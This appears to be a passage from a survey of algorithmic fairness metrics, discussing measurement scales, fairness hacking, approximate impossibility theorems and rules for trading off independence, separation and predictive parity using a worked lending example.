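To see why, suppose each person with the property is in a group of their own. Each group's base rate is 1, so its ratio is that person's score, and all these scores must equal the same number, r. If at least two people have the property, we can then compare one of them with everybody else. If the others' base rate is μ and those without the property have an average score of s, the others' average score is rμ + s(1 − μ). Their ratio is therefore r + s(1 − μ)/μ, which equals r only if s is 0.

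This argument does not require r to be high. A lender could give a score of 0.1 to everyone who would repay and 0 to everyone else, set its threshold at 0.5, and refuse them all. It could even give everyone 0. Stewart thinks this counts against the ratio form, but not decisively, since other criteria could make up for this.

Stewart compares the choice of scale to a debate about how to measure the support that evidence gives a hypothesis. Some philosophers subtract the hypothesis's probability before the evidence from its probability after, while others use the logarithm of the ratio of the two. Raising a probability from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as less support than raising one from 0.5 to 0.7 on the first measure, but more on the second. Branden Fitelson pointed out that many arguments in that field tacitly depend on the choice of measure, and Stewart thinks the same is true of arguments about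 fairness.

Stewart's argument doesn't extend to selection rates. The two forms of base rate tracking are different criteria, and a system can meet one while failing the other. But for independence, a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1 both mean that the selection rates are equal, so the ideal gives no reason to prefer either way of measuring departures from it.

### Do any axioms single out a scale?

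Economists often choose between measures by listing axioms that a good measure should satisfy and proving which measures satisfy them. One natural axiom is that it should not matter whether we count approvals or refusals. Lambert and Zheng (2011) study this axiom in *On the consistent measurement of attainment and shortfall inequality* for quantities with an upper limit, such as health, where we can measure how much people have or how far they fall short. They find that measures of relative inequality fail the axiom, while some measures of absolute inequality satisfy it. Among indices that can be split into inequality within and between groups, only the variance satisfies it. The generalized entropy index that Speicher and colleagues apply to algorithms can be split in this way but is not the variance, so it fails the axiom.

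*Consistent comparisons of attainment and shortfall inequality* objects that the axiom reasonably requires the same ranking whether we start from approvals or refusals, but also requires the same formula for both, which is excessive. Someone who cares about the ratio of approval rates can calculate it from the refusal rates by first subtracting each from 1. This seems right, so ratios are not incoherent, but their users have to say which outcome they care about. Kjellsson, Gerdtham and Petrie (2015), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements*, distinguish three options, each with its own value judgment: absolute inequality, inequality relative to what people have, and inequality relative to what they lack.

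Even the strict axiom wouldn't determine which scale to use for comparing two selection rates. The difference, the odds ratio and the number of bits all stay the same size when we count refusals instead of approvals, yet they lead to different conclusions about X and Y.

The strongest formal argument for bits comes from research on segregated schools. Frankel and Volij (2011), in *Measuring school segregation*, prove that a set of axioms singles out mutual information when districts can have any number of ethnic groups. The result applies to lending if we think of approved and refused applicants as pupils at two schools. In an earlier working paper, *Measuring Segregation*, they note that the Entropy Index, which is mutual information divided by the entropy of group membership, violates two of their axioms. Hertweck and Räz normalize independence in the same way, so the argument for bits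 also counts against their normalization.

The result has limits. For a fixed number of groups, Frankel and Volij's axioms lead to a different family, the Atkinson indices. The axioms are also purely ordinal, so they can rank one district as more segregated than another, but not as twice as segregated. Finally, a measure of segregation treats the two schools alike, while an applicant would much rather be approved than refused.

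There is probably no single right scale, because the measures serve different purposes. The difference is useful to someone who wants to know how many people lose out, the ratio to someone concerned with relative chances, and bits to someone worried about what a decision reveals.

### Which group is worse off?

So far the measures have differed on how large a gap is. Similar metrics can even differ on which group a system favors. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, studied 3,375 homeless households in an American city. Each had received transitional housing, rapid rehousing or a place in an emergency shelter. The researchers used a model's estimate of each household's chance, under each service, of not needing homeless services again within two years.

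They compared groups by improvement, which is how much better a household's service was than its worst option, and by regret, which is how much worse it was than its best option. The actual assignments favored households without children by 0.013 when measured by improvement, but favored households with children by 0.016 when measured by regret. Whether black men or white men fared better also depended on the metric.

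No assignment could equalize both improvement and regret across the two groups, because a household's improvement and regret add up to the distance between its worst and best options. That distance averaged 0.07 for households without children and 0.04 for those with children. The resulting gaps in improvement and regret are only one or two percentage points and rest on estimates, but the same arithmetic would apply to larger gaps.

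Measuring improvement by division instead of subtraction adds another conflict. Suppose one household has a 20 percent chance of staying housed with its worst option and another has a 50 percent chance. If better services raise each chance by 10 points, the improvements are equal by subtraction, but the first household's chance rises by half and the second's by a fifth. In a simplified model, Mashiat and colleagues prove that groups can be equal on both measures only if they have the same mix of such households or everyone gets their worst option. In one of their simulations, switching from subtraction to division reversed which group a random assignment favored.

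### Picking the flattering metric

The vendor of system X can truthfully advertise a selection ratio of 0.80, and the vendor of system Y can truthfully advertise a difference of only 0.05. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) use that term for choosing measurements in this way to hide unfairness. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

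They distinguish two versions. A developer can keep the metric and change which groups it compares, or keep the groups and change the metric. To show that both are possible, they trained a model on an American survey to predict how much health care people would use. They tested it with 12 metrics, and for one of the tests they compared people by 134 yes-or-no attributes. For race, 8 metrics indicated bias against black people and 4 indicated bias against white people, so people could have cited a metric to accuse the model of either bias or to defend it against either accusation.

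Meding and Hagendorff want developers to choose and justify the groups and the metric before seeing the results, ideally in a public registration, and to report the uncertainty. They are less keen on publishing every metric, because contradictory results may leave readers unsure what to conclude. If developers publish them all, they should explain why they dismiss some.

When researchers compare many groups, some gaps will look significant by chance, so a standard correction widens the confidence intervals. In the survey data, the racial gap in true positive rates was 12.1 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After a correction for 134 attributes, the interval included zero. The correction is appropriate for someone who searched all 134 attributes for a sign of bias. But a developer could deliberately add irrelevant attributes until the correction made a real racial gap look like chance.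 Choosing the groups in advance prevents this only if somebody checks that the list is reasonable.

### Comparing degrees on different criteria

Even if everyone agreed to use differences, they would still have to compare a gap on one criterion with a gap on another. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) combines several fairness measures into one by giving each a weight, but a weight only has meaning relative to the scale of the measure it applies to. If we express one gap in percentage points and the other as a fraction, equal weights make the first count a hundred times as much as an equal gap in the second.

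Changing the weights can correct for a change of units, but not for a change from differences to ratios, because differences and ratios are not proportional. Policy 1 has a gap of 0.17 in positive predictive values and none in false positive rates, while Policy 2 has a gap of 0.15 in false positive rates and none in positive predictive values. If we add up the differences with equal weights, Policy 2 is slightly fairer. If we instead measure how far each ratio falls short of 1, Policy 1 scores 0.21 and Policy 2 scores 0.60, so Policy 1 is much fairer.

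The problem arises even within a single criterion. Policy 2 violates separation by 0.05 in true positive rates and by 0.15 in false positive rates. Averaging the two gaps, as one common metric does, assumes that a point of one is as bad as a point of the other. In lending, one gap concerns people who would repay, and the other concerns people who would default.

Counting people is not enough to compare the two policies, because a refused loan and a default are different harms. Under Policy 2, 105 more would-be defaulters in group B would get loans if the lender approved them at group A's rate. Under Policy 1, group B has 64 more defaults than it would if its borrowers repaid at group A's rate. To compare these figures, we would have to know how bad each harm is and for whom.

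A rough exchange rate between two gaps may be enough to compare two systems. Suppose we agree only that a point of the second gap is between half and twice as bad as a point of the first. A system with gaps of 0.05 and 0.04 is then fairer than one with gaps of 0.10 and 0.02 for every rate in that range. The same range does not settle the choice between the lending policies. Policy 1 is fairer if a point of the gap in false positive rates is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a point of the gap in predictive values, and Policy 2 is fairer if it is less.

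## How much the criteria conflict once they are relaxed

If the lender could make every gap small, it would not have to decide how bad each one is. The exact impossibility results only rule out making all the gaps zero at once, so a tolerance of a few percentage points might leave room for a policy that nearly meets every criterion. How much room depends on the base rates, how well the lender can predict repayment, and which criteria and tolerances it chooses.

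### Nearly meeting every criterion

Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem. Calibration and the two balance conditions may each fail by a proportion ε. With ε = 0.05, for example, creditworthy applicants in one group can have an average score 5 percent higher than those in the other. One of two things must then be true. Either the groups' base rates differ by at most f(ε), or prediction is nearly perfect, meaning that creditworthy applicants in each group have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε). The function is

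f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4),

which shrinks to zero as ε does. The proof resembles the exact one. Approximate calibration makes a group's total score nearly equal to its number of creditworthy members, and if the base rates clearly differ, balance is possible only if nearly all of that score goes to the creditworthy.

The theorem is loose at realistic tolerances. A tolerance of 1 percent gives f = 0.105, but a tolerance of 5 percent gives about 0.32. The lender's base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 differ by only 0.2, so the theorem rules out nothing at 5 percent. It restricts this lender only when the tolerance is below about 2.6 percent.

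Matsui Smola and Smola prove a version in which the limit is proportional to the tolerances. If a score is calibrated, then in each group

base-rate gap × average distance between score and outcome ≤ larger balance gap,

where the outcome is 1 for people who repay and 0 for everyone else. If the balance gaps are at most 0.05 and the base-rate gap is 0.2, the average distance can be at most 0.25. Giving everyone in group A a score of 0.5 would produce a distance of 0.5. To get down to 0.25, the lender would have to separate the group much more sharply, for instance by giving half of its members a score of about 0.85 and the other half about 0.15. That is demanding, but it's a long way from the perfect prediction that the exact theorem requires.

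Better prediction does not reduce the conflict between calibration and independence. Calibration requires each group's average score to equal its base rate, so the lender's average scores must be 0.2 apart. To bring them within 0.1 of each other, the lender has to overstate repayment in group B, understate it in group A, or both, by a total of at least 0.1 on average.

### The price of a useful prediction

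For yes-or-no decisions, Matsui Smola and Smola have a simple result about independence and separation. It uses the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which they call the predictive signal. The signal is 0 for a lottery and 1 for perfect prediction. In either group,

selection-rate gap + larger error-rate gap ≥ base-rate gap × signal.

To derive this, recall that a group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. Subtracting group B's rate from group A's and rearranging gives

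selection-rate difference = p_A(TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − p_A)(FPR_A − FPR_B) + (p_A − p_B)(TPR_B − FPR_B).

The last term is the base-rate gap times group B's signal. The other two terms are a weighted average of the differences in error rates, because the weights p_A and 1 − p_A sum to 1. This average can't be larger than the larger error-rate gap. If the selection-rate gap is smaller than the last term, the larger error-rate gap must therefore be at least as large as the difference between them.

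Policy 1 lies exactly on this bound. Its signal is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the two gaps must add up to at least 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Its selection-rate gap is 0.12 and its error-rate gaps are zero. Policy 2 has the same signal in group B, but its gaps add up to 0.22 + 0.15 = 0.37, about three times the minimum.

COMPAS was much further from the bound. Its selection-rate gap was about 0.24 and its larger error-rate gap was about 0.21, for a sum of 0.45. The base rates differed by 0.12 and the signal was below 0.3 in both groups, so the minimum possible sum was about 0.035. Unequal base rates alone therefore forced very little of the disparity that ProPublica found. But reducing that disparity would have affected Northpointe's preferred criterion. With the same error rates for black defendants as for white defendants, about 70 percent of the black defendants labeled high-risk would have been arrested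 again, compared with 59 percent of the white ones.

Along the bound, the lender can narrow the independence gap by widening the separation gap by the same amount. Suppose it keeps Policy 1 for group A but approves 92 percent of creditworthy applicants and 32 percent of would-be defaulters in group B. Both groups then have a selection rate of 50 percent, and the error-rate gaps are 0.12. The lender's model may not be able to produce those rates.

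Reducing the total below 0.12 means giving up signal. If the lender canceled half of Policy 1's loans at random, this would halve the selection-rate gap to 0.06, but it would also halve the signal. Matsui Smola and Smola show that random changes of this kind can reach every point on the bound up to some maximum signal. Up to that maximum, the Pareto frontier (the set of options where nothing can improve without something else getting worse) is a straight line when unfairness is plotted against signal.

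A lottery satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds, even when base rates differ. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) give the example of a bank with two groups of mortgage applicants, whose base rates are 33 and 10 percent. In each group, the bank preselects 30 percent of the applicants who would repay and 30 percent of those who would not, so its selection is unrelated to repayment. They recommend checking for unequal base rates before relying on equal selection rates. Many legal frameworks use equal selection rates because testing for them doesn't require knowing the true outcomes.

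The cost of being close to the lottery can also be expressed in mistakes. For decisions that satisfy separation, Matsui Smola and Smola prove that the share of wrong decisions is at least

min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − selection-rate gap / base-rate gap),

where p is the base rate of the whole population, 0.4 for the lender. With Policy 1's selection-rate gap of 0.12, at least 16 percent of decisions must be wrong, and 20 percent actually are. If the lender insisted on a gap of 0.04, at least 32 percent would be wrong. Refusing everybody would be wrong in 40 percent of cases.

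Above the maximum signal possible with equal error rates, the frontier bends, because the lender can gain more signal only by allowing unequal error rates. Matsui Smola and Smola calculated the frontier for the Adult, COMPAS and California income data. In all 30 of their tests, equalizing error rates reduced the signal only for the easier-to-predict group. They also tested three methods that try to remove group information from data before training. Most versions lay well inside the frontier, so a better method could have made them fairer without losing signal.

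### Counting the feasible combinations

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers have made too much of the impossibility theorem, since practitioners usually accept approximate equality. The paper examines how many combinations of error rates remain possible if each metric may differ between two groups by up to a tolerance γ.

They began with false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy. Imagine a square with every possible false positive rate along one side and every possible false negative rate along the other. Some points in the square are feasible for one group, in the sense that the other group can be within γ of it on all three metrics. Bell and colleagues call these points the fairness region and prove that its area is

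4γ/d − 4γ²/d²,

where d is the base-rate gap. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a base-rate gap of 0.2, like the lender's, the region covers 0.75 of the square.

Even if two groups have identical error rates, their accuracies differ by d × |FPR − FNR|, because the group with more creditworthy members has more chances for false negatives and fewer for false positives. The tolerance on accuracy allows a difference of γ, and shifting the error rates within their own tolerances can offset another γ. A point is therefore feasible if its two error rates differ by at most 2γ/d, which is 0.5 here. The feasible points form a broad diagonal band, and the two corners outside it have a combined area of 0.5² = 0.25.

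The band includes a lender that tosses a coin, with both error rates at 0.5, and a lender that is wrong about everyone, with both at 1. The band is symmetrical, so half of it is decision rules that do worse than random selection. An area of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean a lender has a 75 percent chance of finding a good policy.

Equal accuracy is also much easier to achieve than equal predictive values. Policy 1 meets all three of these conditions exactly, since both of its error rates are 0.2 in both groups and it classifies 80 percent of each group correctly, but its positive predictive values differ by 0.17. The formula therefore cannot determine how serious the conflict in the COMPAS dispute was.

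Bell and colleagues found no simple formula for the conflict between error rates and positive predictive values, so they had a computer count the feasible combinations. They allowed only whole percentages, tried every pair of base rates from 1 to 99 percent, and excluded perfect prediction. With no tolerance, 3,640 combinations were feasible, all with equal base rates. With a tolerance of 0.1, 199,314 were feasible, about 55 times as many. The exact numbers depend on the grid, because a combination counts only if whole percentages satisfy Chouldechova's equation exactly.

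With a tolerance of 0.05, feasible combinations were still common when base rates differed by up to 20 percentage points. They were more common for base rates of 40 and 50 percent than for 10 and 20 percent, although both pairs are 10 points apart. Base rates enter Chouldechova's equation as odds, which differ by a factor of 1.5 in the first pair and 2.25 in the second. More of the feasible combinations had predictive values of at least 75 percent (10,007) than below 25 percent (7,554).

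But a tolerance in percentage points is very lenient when the rates are small. Suppose our lender became more cautious and approved 60 percent of creditworthy applicants in each group, along with 9 percent of would-be defaulters in group A and 4 percent in group B. The predictive values would be 87.0 and 86.5 percent, so every gap would be within 5 percentage points. Yet would-be defaulters in group A would be more than twice as likely to get a loan as those in group B. Bell and colleagues noticed this problem and switched to ratios when they tested real data.

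### Tests on real data

Bell and colleagues used five datasets: Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese students' grades, Taiwanese loans, a Bangladeshi diabetes questionnaire and the American Community Survey. They divided people by sex, race, education or place of residence, which gave them 32 tests. In each test, a program searched for a list of people to select, such as students who would get extra tutoring. At least 30 percent of the people on the list had to be wrongly selected, to imitate an imperfect model. The program tried lists of different sizes and checked whether each group's false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value could be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group, without lowering the overall predictive value.

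This was possible for lists of every size in 15 of the 32 tests, for only some sizes in 14, and for no size in 3. The table gives examples, with list sizes as a percentage of the people in the data.

| Outcome and groups | Lowest and highest base rate | Feasible list sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, by race | 42% and 50% | All |
| Travel time, by race | 49% and 69% | 5–55% |
| Diabetes risk, by sex | 45% and 90% | 5–10% |
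| Ukrainian exam, by sex | 4% and 11% | None |
| German exam, rural and urban | 9% and 27% | None |
| Loan default, by education | 11% and 25% | None |

The base-rate gap alone does not explain these results. The Ukrainian exam had a gap of only 6 points and no feasible list, while travel time had a gap of 21 points and many feasible lists. As in the computer count, the criteria were easier to satisfy together when base rates were near 50 percent. Short lists also tended to help, probably because a good model makes fewer mistakes among the people it is most confident about. Better predictions helped less consistently. When Bell and colleagues lowered the required share of mistakes to 15 percent, short lists became feasible for the German exam, but the other two failures remained. In two tests that had been feasible at every size, the longest lists became infeasible.

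The tests are encouraging, but the program's task was much easier than a lender's. The program was given everyone's true outcome, so it could adjust exactly which mistakes it made in each group until the ratios were right. A lender has to choose before it knows who will default, using information that may be poorer for one group than for the other. Bell and colleagues point out that a model could in principle select the same people, because a function can assign any answer to any person, but such a function would only have memorized the list. The tests prove that suitable lists exist, but Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that would produce them.

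The tolerance was also wide. Policy 1 only just fails it, with predictive values of 0.80 and 0.63, a ratio of 0.79. If the lender lowered group B's true positive rate to 0.78 and its false positive rate to 0.18, all three ratios would be within the tolerance, even though 80 percent of loans in group A would be good and only 65 percent in group B. Many people would not call those predictive values approximately equal.

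*Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) cites these tests as evidence that impossibility theorems often overstate the trade-offs in practice, though it wrongly describes the tests as covering 18 datasets. It recommends that researchers keep using conflicting metrics and work out how much inconsistency is acceptable, instead of settling on one. This is sensible advice, since dropping a metric would hide the concerns of the people who proposed it. But the tests only partly support the advice, because people who have to predict outcomes may well still face a conflict that disappears when all the outcomes are known.

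### Trade-offs as exchange rates

A lender that can't make every gap small can still work out how much of one gap it must accept to reduce another. Policy 3, for example, treats group A as Policy 1 does but has a true positive rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.15 in group B. The lender can implement it by flipping a coin for each applicant in group B to choose between Policy 1 and Policy 2. The last column shows the results of always using Policy 1 for group A and Policy 2 for group B.

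| | Policy 1 | Policy 3 | One step further |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, group B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate, group B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Larger error-rate gap | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Gap in positive predictive values | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Gap in selection rates | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Correct decisions, out of 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,620 | 1,640 |

Moving from Policy 1 to Policy 3 raises the error-rate gaps from 0 to 0.05 and lowers the predictive-value gap by about the same amount, from 0.17 to 0.12. The change takes loans away from 15 creditworthy applicants in group B and from 35 applicants who would have defaulted.

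This rate applies only to that step. Widening the error-rate gap by another 0.05 reduces the predictive-value gap by about 0.07. Each step removes the same 35 bad loans and 15 good ones, but from a smaller total, so the share of good loans rises more each time. For very small changes, each added point of error-rate gap reduces the predictive-value gap by 0.87 points at Policy 1, 1.16 at Policy 3 and 1.61 one step further. The claim that moving toward separation worsens predictive parity is therefore incomplete unless it includes the starting point.

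In other cases, each further reduction in the gap between groups adds more error than the last. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) measures how much accuracy predictions of a quantity, such as income, lose as their distributions in two groups become more alike. In one simulation, removing almost half of the gap between the distributions added only about a quarter of the error that removing all of it would have added. One reason is that the error is squared, so moving every prediction half as far adds only about a quarter as much. In a case like this, a lender would lose much less accuracy by accepting a small gap than by eliminating it.

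The exchange rate also depends on which decision rules the lender may use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with a calibrated score and the same base rates as the lender's, 50 and 30 percent. No single threshold for everybody closes the gap in error rates, but setting a separate threshold for each group can make them equal. A law that prohibits separate thresholds would therefore worsen the available trade-offs, even if the applicants and the model stayed the same.

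A lender can also look for the smallest tolerance that makes its criteria compatible. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) describes a method in which the user sets a tolerance for each criterion. If no available rule meets them all, the method enlarges all the tolerances by the same factor until one does. Suppose the lender wants gaps of at most 0.05 in error rates and predictive values, and its options are the policies between the first and last columns of the table. No policy qualifies at 0.05, but if both tolerances are enlarged to 0.08, a policy qualifies with a true positive rate of 0.72, a false positive rate of 0.12 and a predictive value of 0.72 in group B. The method does not determine whether to loosen one tolerance more than the other, which depends on the application.

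A change can help one criterion and hurt another without being a necessary trade-off. Policy 2 achieves predictive parity by lowering group A's predictive value to 0.75. It approves as many people in group A as Policy 1 does, but 25 of them are would-be defaulters approved in place of creditworthy applicants. Part of the apparent loss from achieving predictive parity therefore comes from worse decisions about group A. A lender that is not yet on the frontier may be able to improve on several criteria at once, as Hertweck and Räz found for independence and separation in 2021.

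Deciding whether a smaller gap in predictive values justifies losing 15 loans requires a rule for choosing a point on the frontier.

### What could change the exchange rate

Some of these limits follow from arithmetic once the base rates are fixed, but better predictions could still change some of the trade-offs. In the table, both groups always have the same error rates, so separation holds, and only the quality of prediction and the base rates vary.

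| Base rates | True and false positive rates | Selection-rate gap | Predictive-value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.8 and 0.2 (Policy 1) | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 1 and 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Better prediction reduces the conflict between separation and predictive parity but increases the conflict between separation and independence. A lender that buys better data can truthfully report that it has reduced the first conflict, but it will also have increased the second. Bringing the groups' base rates closer together reduces both conflicts.

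Independence can also conflict with accuracy. Dai and Xiao cite a result by Han Zhao and Geoffrey Gordon that if selection rates are equal, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the base-rate gap. This is because a group's error rate can't be smaller than the distance between its selection rate and its base rate. For example, if the lender approves 40 percent of each group, at least 10 percent of decisions in each must be wrong, even if it knows exactly who would repay.

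Other trade-offs arise because one group is harder to predict. If two groups have equal error rates, the overall error rate cannot be lower than the best achievable rate in the harder group. Suppose the lender's lowest achievable error rate is 5 percent in group A and 15 percent in group B. Equal error rates would then require at least 15 percent in both, and the additional mistakes in group A would not help anyone in group B.

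The lender's options depend on why defaults in group B are harder to predict. Some defaults follow from events that no model could predict, such as an accident after the loan is made. But the model may also be too simple for group B, be trained on too few past borrowers from the group, or lack useful information, such as rent payment records for people who have never had a credit card. The lender can reduce these last three problems and improve the exchange rate by spending money on models and data, so it would be misleading to present the current rate as mathematically fixed.

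Than also proves that even when the data are clean and a perfect rule exists, no learning method can guarantee similar performance across groups from a limited sample. This is a worst-case result over all possible populations, so it doesn't predict a large gap for any particular lender.

Base rates can change too, though rarely through anything a single lender does. Green's proposals for education, welfare and housing would change them. The recorded base rates may also be wrong. If credit bureaus have listed 50 of group B's 1,000 applicants as likely defaulters because of late payments that the applicants later made in full, the true base rate is 0.35. The base-rate gap is then 0.15, and with a signal of 0.6, the violations of independence and separation need to total only 0.09.

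Equalizing the base rates in a dataset does not equalize them in the population. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. Traditional metrics then indicated parity, but a disparity of about 10 percent remained when measured with data from audit studies, which typically send employers matched applications from fictional candidates. A lender could likewise drop defaulters in group B from its records until both groups appeared to repay equally often, but 700 of the next 1,000 applicants from group B would still default.

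## Rules for choosing a compromise

A lender that is on the frontier and can't change its applicants' base rates still has to choose a policy. These are the gaps between groups under the three lending policies.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates (independence) | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Error rates, larger gap (separation) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Positive predictive values (predictive parity) | 0.17 | 0 | 0.12 |

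Some rules for choosing a compromise depend only on which policy has the smaller gap on each criterion. Others treat a gap of 0.1 on one criterion as exactly as bad as a gap of 0.1 on another, which is a much stronger assumption.

### Rules that use only rankings

The least demanding rule is to discard dominated options. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. None of the three policies dominates another, but Policy 1 would dominate both of the others if the lender dropped predictive parity from its list. The rule requires a list of criteria chosen in advance, and Matsui Smola and Smola proved that no finite list is complete. Longer lists also make the rule less useful, because an option remains if every other option is worse than it on at least one criterion.

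Even this rule can do harm if the list contains only gaps. Canceling half of Policy 1's loans at random would halve one gap and leave the others unchanged, so the reduced policy would dominate Policy 1, even though 320 creditworthy applicants would lose their loans. To prevent this, the lender has to add a measure to the list that leveling down makes worse, such as the number of creditworthy applicants who get a loan.

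Strict priority means choosing the option that does best on the most important criterion and using the other criteria only to break ties. Policy 1 wins if separation or independence comes first, and Policy 2 wins if predictive parity does. Policy 3 never wins, because it is not the best on any criterion.

*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* surveys arguments about which criterion should come first. The philosopher Brian Hedden puts calibration first, arguing that an algorithm can make the best possible predictions from the available information, without being influenced by group membership, and still have unequal error rates. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel object to using error rates as a fairness criterion because they depend on people far from the threshold. Suppose 200 more people with no prospect of repaying apply from group A, and the lender refuses them all.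 Under Policy 1, group A's false positive rate falls from 20 to 14 percent, although the lender treats everyone else as before.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman replies that calibration is about what to believe, while fairness is about how to act. She would compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which indicates how a decision-maker weighs the two mistakes. Under Policy 1, the lender makes one bad loan in group A for every creditworthy applicant it refuses, but 2.3 in group B. Under Policy 2, the ratio is 1 in group A and 0.8 in group B. A more practical reason to limit gaps in error rates, given by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, is that doing so encourages lenders to collect better data about groups they find hard to predict.

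Strict priority accepts any loss on the other criteria for the smallest gain on the first one. Exact ties are rare in real data, so the lower criteria almost never matter. The lender could treat small differences as ties, but then its preferences can form a cycle. Let Policy 4 apply Policy 1 to group A and Policy 2 to group B, which gives a gap of 0.10 in error rates and 0.05 in predictive values. Suppose separation comes first, but the lender ignores differences of 0.05 or less between policies' error-rate gaps. Policy 3 then beats Policy 1 because its gap in predictive values is smaller, and Policy 4 beats Policy 3 for the same reason. But Policy 1 beats Policy 4 because its error-rate gap is smaller by 0.10.

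### Limits, sums and largest gaps

Setting a fixed limit for each criterion avoids this circularity. If the lender accepts gaps of up to 0.10 in error rates, 0.15 in predictive values and 0.20 in selection rates, only Policy 3 passes. This requires no exchange rate between criteria, but the result depends on the limits. If the limit for predictive values is 0.17, Policy 1 passes too, and if it is 0.10, no policy passes. *Operational Research* (Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual practice in machine learning as setting a limit on disparities and then minimizing losses within it. If Policies 1 and 3 both pass, this practice selects Policy 3, which makes 1,620 correct decisions compared with 1,600 for Policy 1.

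The weighted-sum rule multiplies each gap by a weight and picks the policy with the smallest total. This only makes sense if the gaps are on a common scale, and Petropoulos and colleagues note that weights for quantities in different units are hard to justify. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proves that for a model that is calibrated overall, a certain weighted sum of the violations equals a fixed total, called the unfairness budget. These weights depend on how people are distributed across scores and outcomes. They help describe which combinations of violations are possible, but they don't measure how much each violation matters.

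*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) uses weights more modestly. It gives one metric a weight of α and another 1 − α, trains models for many values of α, and plots the results so that stakeholders can look for an acceptable compromise. This is a good way to explore the options, but it can miss some. For example, no weights on the three gaps would select Policy 3. The average of the gaps for Policies 1 and 2, counting Policy 1 twice, is 0.15, 0.05 and 0.11, and none of these is larger than Policy 3's gap on the same criterion. Policy 3's weighted total therefore can't be lower than both of theirs.

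The lender could instead choose the policy whose largest gap is smallest. Across separation and predictive parity, the largest gaps for Policies 1, 2 and 3 are 0.17, 0.15 and 0.12, so the lender would choose Policy 3. This rule also requires comparing gaps across criteria, and it ignores all but the largest gap. A refinement called leximax compares the second-largest gaps if the largest are tied, then the third-largest if those are tied too.

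| Rule | Choice for separation and predictive parity | Choice if independence counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Discard dominated options | All three remain | All three remain |
| Separation first | Policy 1 | Policy 1 |
| Predictive parity first | Policy 2 | Policy 2 |
| Limits of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 | Policy 3 | Policy 3 |
| Smallest sum, equal weights | Policy 2 | Policy 1 |
| Smallest largest gap | Policy 3 | Policy 1, barely |

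Adding a criterion changes the winner under the last two rules, so whoever chooses the criteria strongly influences the result.

*MESD* (2026) uses a weighted version of the largest-gap rule to choose among models for the German credit data. It has three objectives: predictive performance, equal selection rates, and explanations of similar quality for different subgroups. With weights of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, the selection-rate gap was about 0.11. With 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, it was about 0.02. The second setting had the largest gap in explanation quality, 0.0007 compared with 0.0001, even though it gave explanations the most weight. Equal weights, the paper's default, gave a result in the middle. The weight on an objective is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do on that objective.

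### FAIM: mixing distributions of scores

Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Incompatibility*, apply weights to entire distributions of scores. Their method, FAIM (short for Fair Interpolation Method), mixes the three conditions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem: calibration, balance for people who have the property, and balance for people who lack it. It needs past scores, group membership and recorded outcomes, and it works as follows:

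1. In each group, replace every score with the share of people with that score who turned out to have the property. This gives a calibrated distribution.
2. Take the people who lack the property, find a distribution between the two groups' scores, weighted by group size, and move both groups' scores to it.
3. Do the same for people who have the property.
4. For each group, find a distribution between the three from steps 1 to 3, using three weights that add up to 1.
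5. Move the group's original scores to this distribution. Future applicants from the group get a new score by the same conversion.

The "moving" uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible, measured here by squared distance. Moving scores along a line this way keeps people in the same order, so the applicant at the 70th percentile stays there. Suppose the 70th percentile is a score of 0.50 in the first distribution, 0.62 in the second and 0.56 in the third. With equal weights, that applicant gets the average, 0.56.

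In symbols, let W(μ, ν) be the square root of the lowest average cost of moving μ to ν. If μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃ are the three distributions and θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ their weights, step 4 finds the distribution μ that minimizes

θ₁W²(μ, μ₁) + θ₂W²(μ, μ₂) + θ₃W²(μ, μ₃).

A weight of one third on each criterion means that squared distances to the three distributions count equally. It doesn't mean that each criterion is a third satisfied, or that people with different complaints each get a third of what they wanted. The result may also be closer to one distribution than to another. For example, an applicant with scores of 0.70, 0.52 and 0.52 would get 0.58, which is twice as far from the first score as from the others. Anyone defending equal weights on moral grounds would have to explain why squared changes in scores measure what people care about.

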